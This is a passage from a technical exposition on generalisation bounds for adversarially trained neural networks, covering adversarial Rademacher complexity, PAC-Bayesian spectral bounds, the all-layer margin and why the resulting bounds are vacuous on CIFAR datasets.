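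The bound still reflects some patterns seen in experiments. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing the product by the margins removed this growth. The normalised margins were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. The normalised margins for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, resembled those for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

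### Linear classifiers under attack

To bound error under attack, we replace each loss with its maximum over all allowed perturbations. The theorem above still holds, and R becomes the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Yin and colleagues derived this complexity for linear classifiers when the attacker may change each of an input's d coordinates by up to ε.

As in the linear explanation of adversarial examples, the attack lowers the correct class's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has Euclidean length at most W, this sum can be as large as W·√d. The complexity then rises by at most

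ε·W·√d/√n

Yin and colleagues also prove that the complexity under attack is at least the ordinary complexity, and at least a constant times this extra term. If W instead limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights (their ℓ1 norm), the extra term is ε·W/√n, which does not depend on the dimension.

For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, ε·√d is 1.74. The images typically lie about 14 from their average, so the ordinary complexity is about 14·W/√n for centred images, and the attack increases it by only about an eighth. The ℓ1 limit also helps only if a few inputs carry most of the weight. When the weights are spread evenly, the sum of their absolute values is √d times their Euclidean length, so W has to be √d times larger and the advantage disappears. In experiments with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, penalising the absolute weights did reduce the robust generalisation gap.

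Yin and colleagues prove that the family of neural networks whose product bound is at most r has complexity at least a constant times r·ε·√(d/n). Some networks in the family can therefore fit random labels under attack, but training may not produce one of them.

### A common input for two networks

Nobody has a formula for the attacker's best perturbation against a deep network, and taking the maximum over perturbations invalidates the usual proof of an error bound. That proof builds a finite list of networks such that every network in the family gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as one on the list. A shorter list means lower complexity. The proof builds the list layer by layer, treating the outputs of the earlier layers as fixed inputs to the next. Under attack, these inputs are not fixed, because changing the last layer changes the attacker's best perturbation, which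 changes what the first layer receives. The attacker may also perturb the same image differently for two similar networks.

Xiao and colleagues instead compare both networks at a single input, the one where the network with the higher worst-case loss reaches that loss. The other network's loss at this input is at most its own worst-case loss. The two worst-case losses therefore differ by no more than the networks' losses differ at this input.

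Suppose an attacker tries to raise the three-neuron network's score by moving the input at most 0.5 from (1, 1). The highest score the attacker can reach is 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 9.5. If we change the weight 4 to 5, the highest score becomes 10.92, at (1.26, 1.43). The two maxima differ by 1.42. At (1.26, 1.43), the two networks' scores differ by 1.43.

The common input still depends on which two networks are compared, so Xiao and colleagues list weight matrices rather than layer outputs. For l layers of width at most h, and perturbations limited in Euclidean length, they obtain

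R ≤ C·(B + ε)·h·√(l·log l)·M₁·…·M_l/√n

where C is a constant and Mᵢ limits the Frobenius norm of layer i. The factor h arises because a matrix with h² entries needs a long list. They also prove a lower bound of order (B + ε)·M₁·…·M_l/√n for a particular activation and dataset. Better proofs might therefore remove the factors for width and depth, but not the product of norms.

### Noise in the weights

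PAC-Bayesian bounds use a different measure of complexity, which is how much random noise the trained weights tolerate. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation s usually changes no margin by more than γ/2, the gap is at most about

4·√(Q/n), where Q is the sum of squared weights divided by 2s²

plus a small term inside the root. For the three-neuron network, the sum is 37. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.77 if the network tolerates noise of 0.1 and 7.7 if it tolerates only 0.01.

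Under attack, noise in the weights also changes the attacker's best perturbation. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, solve this with the same comparison at a common input, applied to the lowest margin within the attacker's reach. The tolerated noise then depends on the spectral norms, and for k layers of width h the gap is at most

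C·√((B + ε)²·k²·h·ln(kh)·Φ/(γ²·n))

leaving out a small term. Φ is the squared product bound times the sum, over all layers, of the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm.

This bound differs from the ordinary one only in that B becomes B + ε, since an attack can lengthen an input by up to ε. An earlier bound by Farnia and colleagues had an extra term that became infinite if the loss gradient was zero anywhere near the data. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such terms came from the proofs and do not explain why robustness generalises badly. *S2O* (2026), an adversarial training method based on second-order statistics of the weights, uses the 2023 bound as its theoretical framework.

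### The all-layer margin

Both bounds for deep networks multiply norms across layers. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid this by redefining the margin. They add a perturbation to every layer's output, scaled by the length of that layer's input, and look for the smallest combination that makes the network misclassify the example. The all-layer margin is the size of that combination, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared perturbations.

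For example, suppose a network multiplies its input first by 2 and then by 3, and answers "yes" when the result is positive. At the input 1, the output margin is 6. A perturbation of −2 after the first layer brings the result to zero, while one after the second layer would have to be −3. The all-layer margin is therefore 2.

If a network classifies every training input correctly, its error on new inputs is, up to logarithms and a small term, at most

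(C₁ + … + C_k)/√n · √(average of 1/m²)

where m is the all-layer margin of a training input and Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i. The complexities add up because a small change to one layer has the same effect as a perturbation of that layer's output, so it can change the all-layer margin only by about its own size. The output margin has no such protection, since later layers can amplify the change.

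The all-layer margin is hard to compute, but for networks with smooth activations, Wei and Ma bound it from below using the output margin, the lengths of the layers' outputs and the Jacobian norms between layers. These are measured at the training inputs, so the bound depends on the network's slopes near the data instead of its worst-case slopes over all inputs. Under attack, the margin that matters is the smallest one over all the perturbations allowed to the attacker. It is positive only if the network classifies the input correctly under every allowed perturbation, so computing it exactly is at least as hard as verifying the network.

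Wei and Ma also designed a training method that perturbs every layer. Combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it reduced error under attack on held-out images from 48.75 to 45.94 per cent for one network and from 45.47 to 42.38 per cent for a deeper one. These figures are the best results from training runs. They support the method more than the bound, which might still be far above the true error.

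### Bounds in the billions

Xiao and colleagues calculated the 2023 bound, and its counterpart without attacks, for VGG networks on three datasets:

| Dataset | Gap without attack | Bound | Gap under attack | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

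An error rate cannot exceed 1, so none of these bounds excludes any possible error rate. The bounds shrink like 1/√n, so bringing the bound on CIFAR-10 error under attack below 1 would take more than 10²¹ times as many images, if the norms and margins stayed the same. The 2026 bound also exceeds 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

A bound that is far too high could still rise and fall with the gap. The bounds correctly order 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six gaps in the table, but much of this agreement comes from differences between the datasets. Within a dataset, the bounds poorly match how much the gap changes under attack. On MNIST, the gap under attack is 8.6 times the ordinary gap, while the bound is 2.4 times as high. On CIFAR-100, the gap is 3.3 times as large and the bound 49 times as high.

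### Norms as an explanation of the gap

Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the bounds to explain the VGG-19 results at the start of this section. They trained 88 networks and found that adversarial training consistently produced larger products of norms, relative to the margins, than ordinary training did. They attribute the rise in the ordinary gap from 10.45 to 26.34 points to these larger norms, and the further rise to 58.90 points under attack to the factors that do not depend on training, such as B + ε.

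The second attribution is doubtful. If B is 14 and ε is 1.74, replacing B with B + ε raises the bound by about an eighth, while the gap more than doubles. The bound under attack also contains the width h, which is absent from the ordinary bound used for comparison. That factor comes from listing weight matrices, and the 2023 bound shows that attacks need not add any dependence on width.

The evidence about norms is better, because the researchers also changed the norms directly. Stronger weight decay reduced both the norms and the gap, but the networks fit the attacked training images less well, and at the strongest setting training failed completely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small norms may be unable to fit attacked images at all. If so, large norms go with both a low training error under attack and a large gap. The adversarially trained VGG-19 has larger norms and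 a larger gap than the ordinary one, yet it makes far fewer errors under attack.

Correlation across trained networks is also weak evidence that norms cause the gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared 40 complexity measures on ordinary error. Many norm-based measures did badly, and some fell as the gap grew when training involved randomness. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objected that such comparisons average over many settings, which can hide the settings where a measure fails. A measure that causes good generalisation should predict the direction of change in every setting. None of the 24 measures the paper examined did so, although some worked in most settings.

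### From the law of robustness to the gap

Bubeck and Sellke described the connection between their law of robustness and robust generalisation as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study it for squared error. They consider all functions with Lipschitz constant L and outputs between −1 and 1, and labels with noise of variance σ². If E is the mean squared error on unaltered training inputs and the attacker can move each input by up to ρ, then

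gap ≥ σ² − (√E + L·ρ)²

An attack can change each output by at most L·ρ, which limits the error on attacked training inputs. On new inputs, no function can predict the noise, so the expected error is at least σ². If σ² = 0.25 and the training labels are fitted perfectly, the gap between these two errors is at least 0.24 when L·ρ is 0.1, but the bound falls to zero when L·ρ reaches 0.5. A smoother fit to noisy labels has a larger guaranteed gap because attacks raise its training error less.

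The adversarial Rademacher complexity gives an upper bound on the same gap. For Lipschitz functions on a bounded region, this complexity is at most a constant factor larger than the ordinary Rademacher complexity. Combining the two bounds gives a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), the same order Wu and colleagues found without attacks.

More and colleagues then consider only functions with a low loss under attack, and find that the lower bound on L depends on ρ. For an almost perfect fit, the bound levels off near σ/ρ as n grows, so it approaches about 5 if σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1. They conclude that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes at this local scale. But a function with a low loss under attack also has a low loss without one, so their inequality with ρ = 0 applies to the same functions, and that bound still grows like n^(1/d). The levelling off therefore comes from a weakness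 in the argument for ρ above zero, and does not show that these functions can be smoother.

The paper contains no experiments, and its bounds do not involve the number of parameters. It also does not show that a low training error under attack leads to a low error on new inputs.

### Bounds below 1

Some PAC-Bayesian bounds on error without an attack are low enough to be informative. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) obtains such bounds for trained networks without modifying them. According to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), these bounds are still much weaker than estimates from held-out test data.

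Informative bounds under attack cover narrower cases. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) obtains them for an error rate averaged over perturbations, so a network could satisfy the bound and still fail against the worst perturbation. Mustafa and colleagues derived informative bounds for stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) computes bounds on error under attack from the training data alone, but only for linear models.

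Held-out data give a much simpler bound for networks with certified radii. Hu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent at a perturbation limit of 36/255. If the 10,000 test images are a random sample and nobody used them to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99 per cent confidence that its certified accuracy on new images from the same source is above 80.2 per cent. The same calculation for robust accuracy would give a bound only for the attack used in the test.
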